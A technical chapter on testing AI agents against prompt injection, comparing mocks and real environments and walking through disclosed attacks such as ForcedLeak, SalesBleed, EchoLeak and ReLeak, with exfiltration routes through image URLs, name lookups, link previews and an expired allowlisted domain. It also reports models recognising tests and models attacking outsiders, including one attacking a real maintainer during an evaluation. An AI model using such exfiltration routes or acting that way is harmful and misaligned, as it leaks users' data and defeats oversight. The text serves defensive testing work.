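A tester who attacks the Alder assistant a thousand times does not want to send real emails each time. Testers usually replace the email service, and often the ticket and record services too, with substitutes that return responses in their place. What the test can prove depends on the substitutes.

### Five kinds of replacement

Programmers often call any such replacement a mock, but there are at least five kinds. From least to most faithful, they are:

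- **Fixed reply.** The tool returns the same prepared text whatever the request, such as one invented customer record.
- **Mock that checks calls.** The replies are still prepared, but the mock records each call and compares its arguments and credentials with what the tester expected.
- **Working fake.** A simplified program keeps its own state. If the assistant sends an email, the message appears in a fake outbox and a later search finds it.
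- **Imitation by a language model.** A second model reads the tool's description and the call, then writes a plausible reply.
- **Separate copy.** The real service's software runs with test accounts and invented data.

The fourth kind, an imitation, doesn't always rank above the third. It can cover tools that nobody has time to program, but unlike a carefully written fake, it may contradict itself.

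The table shows which of the five stages of an attack each kind can test when the harness and gateway are real and all the services behind them are replacements.

| Replacement | 1. Text reaches the model | 2. Model proposes the call | 3. Controls admit it | 4. Call executes | 5. Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | No | Yes, mainly the first call | Gateway only | No | No |
| Mock that checks calls | No | Yes, mainly the first call | Gateway only, with the credentials attached | No | No |
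| Working fake | By the fake's rules | Yes, over several calls | Gateway only | By the fake's rules | By the fake's rules |
| Imitation by a model | As the imitator guesses | Yes, over several calls | Gateway only | As the imitator guesses | As the imitator guesses |
| Separate copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its permissions match | Yes | Only if the route out is real too |

### A mock repeats its author's belief

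Suppose a developer believes that the record service compares the caller's company with the record's company. The developer writes a mock that does this and returns "forbidden" when the companies differ. A scripted model in a Birch employee's session requests an Alder customer's record. The mock denies the request and the test passes.

In production, the harness calls the real record service through one shared account that is allowed to read both clients' records. The service checks only that account's rights, so it returns the Alder record. The test showed only that the developer's rule denies the requests the developer wrote it to deny, and it would have passed every time.

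A mock could still have exposed the fault if the tester had made it check that the credential on each call was the employee's own. The shared account would have failed that check. This works because the system's real harness attaches the credential.

A mock of the model can be wrong in the same way. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied hostile text in the logs that a language model reads for security staff. Its mock model, calibrated on earlier research, predicted that a blunt instruction to override the model's orders would succeed 92% of the time with no defences, but it never succeeded against the real model, gpt-4o-mini. For a subtler attack on the model's summaries, the mock predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%. Running the real model was the only way to tell which prediction was accurate.

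### What a mock can prove

Tests with mocked tools are fast, safe and repeatable. Testing with ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a model imitates the tools, takes about 15 minutes, while a real sandbox would take about 8 hours, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, simulates hostile results because manipulating a real search engine's rankings could harm other users. *Mind the GAP* (2026) used mock tools so that its experiments involved no real personal data. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, avoids live services because they change between runs, so its scores could not be compared over time.

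For stage two, a mock can also be as good as the real service, because the model proposes a call before the tool runs. A log showing that the assistant read the hostile ticket and then proposed emailing a record to an outsider is proof of that proposal, whether the email tool was real or mocked. The evidence about later calls is less certain because those calls depend on earlier replies. If a mock returns an empty result where the real service would return a customer record, the attack may stop because there is no record to send.

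One direct comparison supports this, although it did not involve attacks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gave four models 320 pairs of tasks, with simulated tools in one version and real tools in the other, and counted how often a model falsely claimed to have used a tool. The rates differed by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the models called tools equally often in both versions. In 23 of the 33 pairs with different results, the model called a tool in only one version, so the runs differed before any tool had executed. According to the paper, this pilot used only OpenAI models and does not validate simulated tools for injection tests.

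A proposed call still proves little about the later stages. Zhu and Cai point out that a call that matches the expected one may be unauthorized or fail to produce the expected result. *SafeSearch* describes its attack success rate as a measure of susceptibility in a controlled simulation, not of how often deployed agents fail.

### Contract tests

A *contract test* sends the same requests to the replacement and to the real service and compares the replies. If they differ, the developer corrects whichever is wrong. The maker of the support assistant could then run its tests with mocks on every code change and the slower contract tests against test accounts perhaps once a day.

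In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to build fakes of applications such as Slack and Instagram. They argue that a tool's documentation often omits implicit constraints and how the tool handles errors, so they first called the live services from test accounts and recorded the replies. They sent valid requests, then invalid versions with a value of the wrong type, a missing field, a number out of range or a contradictory combination of values. A language model then wrote code that reproduced the recorded behaviour.

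All four kinds of bad request are malformed or make no sense. A security test also needs well-formed requests from callers without permission. For the record service, the contract should include a request from a Birch employee for an Alder record, one with an expired session and one from a caller with no login.

Such a test can find the fault in the example only if the tester calls the real service with the shared account that the harness uses in production. If the tester uses the Birch employee's own credential instead, the service may well deny the request, as the mock did, and the two will appear to agree. OWASP similarly recommends running injection tests with the same permissions and configuration as in production.

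Contract tests cover only the requests on their list, and a fake can behave differently from the real service on any other request. *MultiVerse* simulates the documented behaviour of its services, so it leaves out undocumented rules, and by default it does not reproduce outages or quota errors. An attack that depends on a tool failing halfway would need another kind of test.

### Where the benchmarks stand

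Three early benchmarks established the main designs. InjecAgent is close to the fixed-reply end. In each of its 1,054 cases, a tool's reply contains hostile text, and the benchmark tests whether the agent then calls the attacker's tool, which is a stage-two result. ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be realistic, so nearly a third were false alarms. AgentDojo is a working fake. Its simulated bank, inbox and other services keep their state, and it scores an attack by their final state and the calls made along the way, according to Sakib and colleagues.

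Several newer benchmarks also use working fakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated pipeline generates the scenarios and tools, and every tool call only updates data in memory. Other benchmarks mix real and simulated parts. *AgentCanary* (2026), for example, lets agents run real commands in a container with its own name lookup, web and mail services, but simulates outside business tools.

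In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also run real code in containers and add a local server that acts as the attacker and receives any stolen test data. This lets them check separately whether an attack persuaded the model, whether the action ran and whether it caused harm. For example, a hostile program might run but fail to download anything because the machine lacks the necessary software. They also observe the environment during the run, since a program can create a forbidden folder that a later cleanup step deletes before anyone inspects the final state.

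Few agent-safety benchmarks are this realistic. The *Taxonomy* survey classified 34 of 40 as sandboxed, four as running in containers, one as imitated by a model and one as live. It puts AgentDojo in the container group even though its services are simulated, so the count of realistic benchmarks is, if anything, too high.

### Ten servers with real tools

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers, which offered 122 tools for work such as managing cloud machines, databases, files and email. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 hostile ones. The ordinary requests needed 5.67 tools on average. The team paired each of them with five randomly chosen attacks, for 500 attack cases per model and setting.

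The two settings were agent designs, one that decides each step after seeing the previous step's result and one that writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

These rates are far higher than many from simulated tools. In the ToolFence experiments described earlier, attacks on an undefended Qwen3-max agent in AgentDojo succeeded 21.2% of the time. This comparison does not show that real tools make agents four times as vulnerable, because the attacks also differed. The ToolFence experiments used six fixed templates, while Zhang and colleagues had a model give each hostile request a plausible reason that suited the context. The tasks and tools differed too.

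The study is also less realistic than "real-world tools" might suggest. The test software inserted the hostile text into the agent's work, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could insert it. The agents had no added defences. The paper does not specify whether the study counted an attack as successful when the agent proposed the harmful call or only when the call changed something.

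Comparing the two agent designs is more informative because both used the same servers and the same pool of attacks. Having the agent plan first lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points for three models and raised it by 2 points for DeepSeek-V3.

The *Taxonomy* survey argues that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. However, it compares benchmarks with different tasks, so the tasks could account for some or all of the difference. Isolating the effect of realism requires running the same attacks with mocked tools and in a more realistic environment.

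### The same attacks in simulation and on GitHub

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, did this for agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. GitHub starts a temporary machine for each review, where the agent works with access to the project. The team wrote ten attack tasks, combined them with five models and two user requests, and kept the 69 combinations that it could run both live and in all three early benchmarks. In the live runs, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded.

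| Simulator | Real successes found, of 14 | False alarms, of 55 | Agreement with live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the best agreement found none of the real attacks. Anyone could match their score by answering "safe" 69 times.

The missed attacks depended on details of the live machine. For example, downloading a project's code can leave an access token in a settings file. The simulators had no such file, so when a model obeyed the attacker and looked for the token, it got an empty reply and the simulator scored the attack as a failure. In such cases the simulation was right about stage two but wrong about stage four, and a tester who read the log of proposed calls would have seen the danger.

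The false alarms, by contrast, occurred because AgentDojo's simulated tools lacked two protections that the live sandbox had. The sandbox hid a credential from the agent's commands and blocked connections to outside servers.

AgentDojo's miss rate of 71% should not be applied to attacks in general. Six of the ten tasks relied on features that exist only on the live machine, and two more relied on limits that only the live sandbox enforces. The 69 combinations share those ten tasks, so they are not 69 independent pieces of evidence. Isbarov and colleagues note that the three benchmarks were not designed for this purpose, and that a simulator with the missing features would do better. However, the errors went in both directions, so no simple correction can turn a simulated rate into a real one.

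A live test can also mislead if it starts with access that a real attacker would not have. In one test, an attack meant to make an agent attach a release label to unreviewed code worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account, GitHub never started the agent, because of a rule about changes proposed from copies of a project. The team dropped the attack from its results because an outsider could not have carried it out.

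### Models that recognize a test

Simulated services can also affect stage two if the model notices that they are not real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognize tests when asked, but it doesn't show that the model suspects a test while working or acts on that suspicion.

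There is mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one run, the model reasoned that the right answer was probably to refuse but carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being tested. In some, behaviour shifted in different directions for different models, and in another the effects were small at most.

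An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, illustrates both problems. The researchers gave eight models simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether they attacked people outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better with real people at risk. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much less often, but they were also much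 more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. The researchers could not tell whether these models had improved or had only become better at spotting tests.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. The investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, during an evaluation with internet access, attacked the maintainer of a real software project while stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

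None of these results concerns resistance to prompt injection, so the maker of the support assistant can't tell in advance whether recognition would raise or lower its attack success rate. The maker can, however, make recognition less likely with a more realistic simulation. Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools of a coding agent while a second model tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the team gave the imitating model the original conversation, the project's code, a database of recorded calls and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

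To make a test less obvious to the Alder assistant, the tester can fill the fakes with believable tickets and replies recorded from a test account, instead of "Customer 1" and "test@example.com". The tester can also search the model's reasoning, where visible, for remarks about a test and report those runs separately. Tests of the gateway with a scripted model don't need these steps, because a script behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

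## Testing the whole path in a realistic environment

A good fake can replace one service, but some faults lie in the connections between services. To find them, the maker of the Alder and Birch assistant has to send a hostile ticket through the same form, harness, filters and browser as an ordinary ticket, then check whether anything leaked.

### Faults that appear only in the assembled system

An adversarial model test usually puts the hostile text straight into the model's input. A real ticket first passes through code that may shorten it, remove its formatting or extract text from an attachment. This code can break an attack that worked in the model test, or help an attack succeed. For example, white text on a white background is invisible to an employee who opens the ticket, but the model receives it as ordinary text once the code strips the colours.

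The assembled system also uses the credentials that the harness actually attaches. A mock can check which credential arrives, but testing what that credential can read requires the real record service.

The order of the filters matters too. Suppose one filter removes links to outside sites from the assistant's answers, and other code turns plain web addresses into clickable links. Both work in their own tests. But if the filter recognizes only finished links and runs first, an address passes through as plain text and becomes a link afterwards. Timing can cause a similar fault. If the application displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the browser may fetch an image before a filter that waits for the complete answer can remove it.

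Finally, an answer that looks harmless in a log can leak data when a browser displays it. Browsers load images automatically, and chat programs often fetch a linked page to preview it. Either request can carry data out, and so can the DNS lookup that precedes it.

### Building the test

For the support assistant, the test could proceed as follows:

1. **Copy the production system.** Use the same code, model version, prompts, filters, allowlists and browser settings. Give each account the same rights as in production but a different password, and fill the copy with invented customers. Compare the two configurations automatically before each round, because one forgotten difference, such as a filter that a developer switched off last month, can change the result.
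2. **Plant canaries.** Put a different marker in each place an attacker might want to read, such as a Birch customer's record, another Alder customer's ticket and a file in the sandbox. Short strings of lower-case letters and digits work best, because name lookups ignore capitals and allow at most 63 characters between dots.
3. **Enter as an outsider.** Submit the ticket through Alder's public form, without an employee account. Writing it directly into the database would skip the ingestion code and might give the test access that no outsider has.
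4. **Do an employee's ordinary work.** Log in as an Alder test employee, open the assistant in a real browser and ask a normal question about the ticket. If the assistant's answers also appear in Slack or a phone app, repeat the test there.
5. **Listen from outside.** Run a name server, a web server and a mailbox beyond the system's boundary, for the reason that the AgentCore case made clear. Check that each one works before the first run.
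6. **Judge by effects.** Search the listener's records for canaries, and compare the copy's data, files and sent messages before and after the run. An unexpected request to the listener is evidence of an open route even if it contains no recognizable canary, since the model may have encoded the data. Record separately whether the employee got a correct answer.
7. **Repeat.** Reset the tickets, memories and caches between runs, so that the assistant does not remember the previous attack. Fix the number of runs in advance.
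8. **Clean up.** Delete the hostile tickets from the search index and the assistant's memory as well as from the ticket list. Cancel the test credentials and take any test domains off the allowlists. Leave the listener on for a few more days to catch late requests.

For step 5, the copy needs the same outbound rules as production. If the copy can't send anything to the outside world, it is safe, but the test can't show whether production would have let the data out. Using invented data keeps a successful attack from harming anyone.

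### Running each attack twice

If the live model refuses the ticket, the run barely tests the controls behind it, and a fault in them can go unnoticed. The tester can run each attack again in the same copy with a scripted model that proposes the attacker's calls and writes the attacker's reply. The harness, credentials, services and browser stay the same.

The scripted run should start from a harmless ticket. If it started from the hostile one, a screening filter might recognize the text and end the run before the script proposed anything. The later controls would then appear to have worked without having been tested, and a reworded ticket could still get past the filter.

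In the notation of the five stages, and treating the attacker's calls as one fixed sequence, the chances of harm in the two runs are

P(live) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

P(scripted) = p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Dividing the live rate by the scripted rate gives p₁ × p₂, the chance that the hostile text reaches the model and the model follows it. Suppose 3 of 100 live runs leak a Birch record and every scripted run does. Then the ticket reaches the model and the model follows it about 3% of the time, and nothing behind the model stops the attack. If P(scripted) is zero, that sequence of calls can't do harm whichever model proposes it, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

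The two runs can produce four pairs of results:

| Live model | Scripted model | What it means for Birch's record | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | No leak | A control probably stopped the scripted calls | Find the denial in the log, then script other routes |
| No leak | Leak | Only the model, or a filter in front of it, protected the record | Repair the control before release |
| Leak | Leak | The path is open and the model sometimes follows the ticket | Take the feature offline and repair the control |
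| Leak | No leak | The live model used a route missing from the script, or the runs differed | Replay the live model's output as a new script |

As with the direct tool calls, the scripted attack needs a permitted counterpart that should succeed. This version of the script looks up an Alder customer and emails that customer.

Developers are most likely to argue about the second row, because they may see little reason to delay a release if the live model never leaked the record in 500 runs. But the maker promised that no Birch record would ever reach Alder, and one scripted leak disproves that. The 500 runs only put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate of that ticket with that model.

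If data leaks in the live run but not in the scripted run, the two may have used different routes. For example, the script might have tried to email the record, which the gateway blocked, while the live model put it in an image URL. The tester can check this by replaying the live model's exact output. If the replay leaks too, it gives the tester a repeatable test of the new route. Otherwise, the cause may be timing, a cached result or some other difference between the runs.

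Paired runs add little for harmful calls that the gateway permits. A scripted model can always send an Alder customer a false refund promise, so the only informative result is how often the live model sends one.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, and Agentforce is its platform for AI agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a Web-to-Lead form on a public website. Whatever a visitor types into the form becomes a *lead*, a record of a possible customer, in the company's CRM. Like Alder's ticket form, the Web-to-Lead form puts strangers' text where an agent will later read it.

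According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma reported an attack through this form to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The researchers submitted a lead whose text contained instructions. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in the URL of an image it added to its answer. Willison points out in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce already had a rule restricting where the browser could load images from.

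However, the rule's allowlist included a domain whose registration had expired. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* reports that Noma registered it again for $5. The browser then sent the data to a site that Noma controlled. The browser applied the rule correctly, but the rule identified a trusted site by its domain name, regardless of who owned the domain.

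Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted URLs for agents on 8 September 2025. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes the company as saying that its patches prevent agents' output "from being sent to untrusted URLs". According to PromptArmor, a security company, when the Salesforce web app displays an agent's answer, it replaces every address that is not on the list with a placeholder, so the browser has nothing to fetch.

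This blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent was still just as likely to obey instructions in a lead. By April 2026, another company, Capsule Security, had found that attackers could use public forms to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* mentions an attack called PipeLeak that avoided the trusted-URL check by sending the data in an email.

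### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026, the research team Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, which started with the same kind of form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes Zenity's report. An outsider submitted a lead containing hidden instructions, and an agent later processed it as part of its normal work. The agent retrieved company names and deal sizes and sent them out through name lookups, which evaded the link redaction. The attacker needed no Salesforce login, and no employee had to click anything.

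三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese account of the same research, that the agent that read the lead could also read the Accounts records, so it needed no stolen credential to obtain the data. Zenity confirmed two ways of sending the data without a click, one by displaying an image and the other through Slack's link preview. Both begin with a name lookup, which fits Poireault's description.

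Zenity reported the problem on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the redaction bypass on 18 August, and according to 三村, Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. A related fault let Agentforce post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels under its own name, and some of the actions that wrote to Slack did not ask the user for confirmation. Zenity confirmed the last of the fixes for this fault on 21 September.

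Neither company has published the tests that Salesforce ran before these disclosures, but the attacks make it fairly clear what separate tests would have shown:

| Test | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Form alone | Accepts a stranger's text, as intended | The same |
| Model alone, with a hostile lead | Follows the instructions in at least some runs | The same |
| Permission to read the records | Allows the agent's request | Allows it, including for Accounts |
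| URL control, with an ordinary outside address | Blocks the image | Redacts the link |
| URL control, with a test aimed at the fault | Finds a listed domain that anyone can register | Finds that a name lookup still leaves |

The form, the permission check and the ordinary URL test would all have passed. The model test would have failed, but a developer could reasonably have tolerated some failures because the URL control was expected to stop any leak. Someone had to combine the results to see that an outsider's text could control an agent with access to valuable data, and that only the URL control could then prevent a leak.

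An integrated test might not have caught ForcedLeak. A tester using an ordinary listener would have seen the browser block the image, because the listener's domain was not on the allowlist. To find the fault, the tester would have had to try the listed domains one by one. A well-designed control test is better for this fault, because looking up who owns each domain is quicker.

The case for an integrated test is stronger for SalesBleed. A tester with a canary in an Accounts record, a real browser and a log of name lookups could have caught the leak without knowing how the redaction would fail, but would still have needed an answer that triggered the bypass. A scripted model could have tried many address formats much faster than a live one, but this could have revealed the leak only if the test included the programs that display the answers. PromptArmor describes redaction inside the Salesforce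 web app, so a test of that app alone might have missed the leak through Slack.

Zenity, quoted by Poireault, warns that other products have "the same three ingredients sitting in the same place": outsiders' records, rich content in answers and access to sensitive data. The Alder assistant has all three if it can display images or links. The maker could remove the rich content by showing answers as plain text, and users would lose very little.

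### Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email, chats and files, has had the same problem for longer. According to Zenity, researchers had been extracting data through images since June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated the technique on a Bing agent. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, an email made Copilot put private data in an image's address. The attack got past several defences in succession, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injections and a filter that removed external links (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

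Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and researchers then found other ways through:

| Attack | Disclosed | What the user did | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | An image in the answer |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Clicked a link | Three weaknesses in a chain |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Made an ordinary request | An image, a link to a saved file, or code |

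Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the attack could steal emails, meeting details and login codes. Two of the weaknesses were familiar from ordinary web security, as The Next Web explains. One was *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. The other was a race condition in the code that cleans up HTML, where the outcome depends on whether the cleaning finishes before the browser acts on the content. A test that gave the cleaning code a hostile page and inspected its output would have passed, because the output would have been clean.

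Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more attacks that each began with an email. The recipient never had to open it, because Copilot retrieved it while handling some other request. In one version, the browser loaded an image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the data reached the attacker's server from there. A rule that trusts Microsoft's own sites would allow the request to Bing, so the tester has to check where the data ends up.

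The version that used code was simpler. Microsoft's documentation stated that Copilot's sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block failed. A direct test of the sandbox might have found this without any email or model. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

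Cato Networks, whose researchers exposed ReLeak, sells protection against such attacks. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Published cases cannot show how much progress there has been, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. Copilot may well be much harder to attack than it was in 2025. Cato also knows of no customer that ReLeak affected.

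The cases show why replaying an old attack is a weak test of a repair. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the original email would have failed every time, even though other routes from the inbox to an outside server remained open. The maker of the support assistant should keep each past attack as a test, but it should also test that no canary reaches the listener by any route, adding new entry points and exits to the tests as the product gains them.

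### Costs and limits

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the assistant has five places where outsiders' text can enter, three programs that display its answers and six possible exits. That makes 90 combinations, or 1,800 runs if the tester repeats each 20 times. At two minutes per run, the test takes 60 hours. The scripted runs need no hostile text, so they have only 18 combinations of program and exit. The maker could run those before every release and run the full set only after changes to the model, the filters or how answers appear.

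Even 1,800 runs cover only the routes that somebody thought of. They may miss an expired domain on an allowlist or a chat program that a client connected last week. The copy also goes out of date whenever a client changes its settings, for example if Alder allows the assistant to post in its Slack channels.

It can be hard to tell why a run ended as it did. A leak may have passed four controls, any of which should have stopped it, and when nothing leaks, the attack may have failed at any stage. Logs from each stage help narrow down the cause, and the tester can then change one part at a time and rerun the attack. For example, if switching off the link filter makes no difference to a scripted leak, the filter was not protecting that route.

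The greatest danger is that the copy is not fully separate from production. It might use the production search index or send mail through the real email account, so a hostile ticket meant for a test employee could reach a real one. A capable model may also go further than the tester intended, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software maintainer during an evaluation. Before sending the first hostile ticket, the tester should try to reach production from the copy, using the copy's credentials, and confirm that every attempt fails.

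Some faults exist only in production, so the maker may want to run a few tests there. These tests should use accounts at a fictitious client company, canary records in place of customer data, and a script that asks for one named record. If the script asked for "all customers" instead, a successful test would cause a data breach by sending real customer data to the listener.

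## Combining the results into a security claim

The maker of the Alder and Birch assistant now has records of denied calls, canary searches, listener logs and attack success rates. Its clients will want to know what these results together prove. The maker can show them with a structured *assurance argument*, which splits a claim into smaller claims and includes the evidence for each, along with the reasoning and assumptions that connect them. Engineers use such arguments for railways and nuclear plants.

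For the promise that no Alder session can obtain a Birch record, the argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every route to the records passes a tenant check | Code review and a list of routes | A forgotten route |
| The check takes the tenant from the login | Forbidden calls sent without the model | A disguise that nobody tried |
| Every record has the right tenant label | Canaries uploaded through the real ingestion route | Older records with wrong labels |
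| Production matches the tested copy | Automatic comparison of the two configurations | A setting changed after the test |

The security claim holds only if all four smaller claims are true. A thousand more denied calls would strengthen the evidence for the second claim but would not reveal a forgotten route.

Zhu and Cai describe the limits of several kinds of evidence. One successful run shows that a system can do something, but not how often it will. A protocol specification defines required checks but doesn't show that any given software performs them, so the maker can't cite MCP's authorization rules as evidence about its own server. A model developer's system card reports the developer's own tests, which often haven't been independently replicated. The maker can use the card to choose a model, but the results may not apply to the assistant, which has a different harness and different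 tools.

### Three weak claims, rewritten

A security claim needs to state the property, the attacker, the configuration, the test, the result and whatever remains untested. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes an unnamed team that tested a chatbot against known attacks to make sure it would not reveal its system prompt. Two days after launch, a user obtained the prompt with a variation that the test suite did not contain. The team could truthfully say it had tested the chatbot, but that claim would leave out the attacker and the untested attacks.

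Suppose the maker's sales team wants to claim that the assistant "cannot leak customer data", "is immune to prompt injection" and "runs code in an isolated sandbox". The table replaces each claim with one that tests could support. The test results in it are invented.

| Part | Customer data | Prompt injection | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No Alder session can obtain a Birch record through the record service or ticket search | Ticket text seldom makes the assistant propose emailing a record to an outsider | A refunds job cannot send data to an outside server |
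| Attacker | Controls every model output in an Alder session | Knows the defences and has 150 adaptive attempts per scenario | Controls the program in the sandbox |
| Configuration | Release 4.2, with production credentials and rules | Release 4.2, with the filter on and the model version logged | Release 4.2, with current network rules and a role without permissions |
| Test | Direct calls, canary searches and a review of every known route | Attacks on 60 scenarios | A marker sent by each listed route, with a listener outside |
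| Result | None of 180 forbidden requests returned data, and all 40 permitted ones worked | The assistant proposed the call in 4 scenarios | No marker arrived, and the listener passed its own check |
| Untested | Response times and backups | Attached images and languages other than English | Escape from the virtual machine and unlisted routes |

The original claim about customer data covered disclosure to another client, an employee without the necessary rights, an outsider or the model provider. Each of these needs its own evidence, and the rewritten claim covers only disclosure to another client.

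A claim that the model is "immune" has to be restated as an attack success rate, because no set of attacks can rule out a better one. If a thousand attacks in a row failed, that would support only an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate, and only for similar attacks. The claims about records and the sandbox can still be absolute. NVISO notes that tests of the ordinary code around a model can still check for exact results, while tests of the model's behaviour need acceptable limits.

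The rewritten claims are less useful in an advertisement, but a client can check them. For example, Alder might ask for a test in French if many of its tickets are in French.

### Which test settles which claim

In the next table, a test is *decisive* if the claim lacks adequate support without it. A *supporting* test can expose a mistake in the argument but cannot replace the decisive test. A test is *irrelevant* if passing it adds no support for the claim. Failing an irrelevant test can still matter. For example, a Birch record that appears during a model test disproves the claim about separation.

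| Claim | Control test | Adversarial model test | Integrated environment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can read and change only what their rights allow | Decisive | Irrelevant | Supporting |
| Nothing of Birch's can reach Alder | Decisive | Irrelevant | Supporting |
| Sandbox jobs cannot send data outside | Decisive | Irrelevant | Supporting |
| Displayed answers cannot send data outside | Supporting | Irrelevant | Decisive, with a scripted model |
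| Hostile tickets seldom produce a harmful proposal | Irrelevant | Decisive | Supporting |
| False refund promises seldom reach customers | Supporting | Decisive | Supporting |

The claim about displayed answers needs an integrated test because the leak may occur only when a browser or chat program handles the answer. A control test can confirm that the gateway permits false refund promises, but how often customers receive one depends mainly on the model.

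### Multiplying the five stages

If Sᵢ means that an attack passes stage i of the five, from the text reaching the model to the harm itself, then

P(harm) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃) × P(S₅ | S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄)

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula is always correct, but each factor has to describe the attacks that passed the earlier stages.

Suppose attackers send 10,000 hostile messages. The model proposes the forbidden call in 0.2% of cases, and the control admits 5% of forbidden calls. Assume that every message reaches the model and every admitted call causes harm. The expected number of breaches is

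10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 1

Even in this case, the chance of at least one breach is about 63% if the messages are independent.

The 5% needs a closer look. A deterministic control does not admit a given call 5% of the time, so the figure probably means that it admitted 5 of the 100 disguised calls that a tester happened to try. An attacker who finds one of those five can use it in every message. If the model still proposes the call 0.2% of the time, the result is

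10,000 × 0.002 × 1 = 20

This twentyfold increase requires no change to the model or the control. Similarly, in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the hardened checks let through few attack variants, but a compromised model that tried every variant still succeeded in most episodes.

Dependence can also reduce the harm. If the model never proposes any of the five calls that the control admits, its 20 proposals cause no breaches. The two rates alone are therefore consistent with anything from 0 to 20 breaches. Without further evidence, the maker can claim only an upper bound of 20 expected breaches, because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one. Even this bound holds only if the 0.2% rate applies to the attackers in question. An attacker who raised that rate to 5% could cause 500 breaches.

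Two layers can also fail for the same reason. If one model screens messages and another approves calls, the same persuasive text may fool both. Yang's two model judges missed the same actions far more often than the product of their individual miss rates would predict.

Rates may also have different units. An attempt-level rate for the model is measured per message, while a control's failure rate may be measured per scenario, with the attacker trying many calls in each, so multiplying the two does not produce a meaningful rate.

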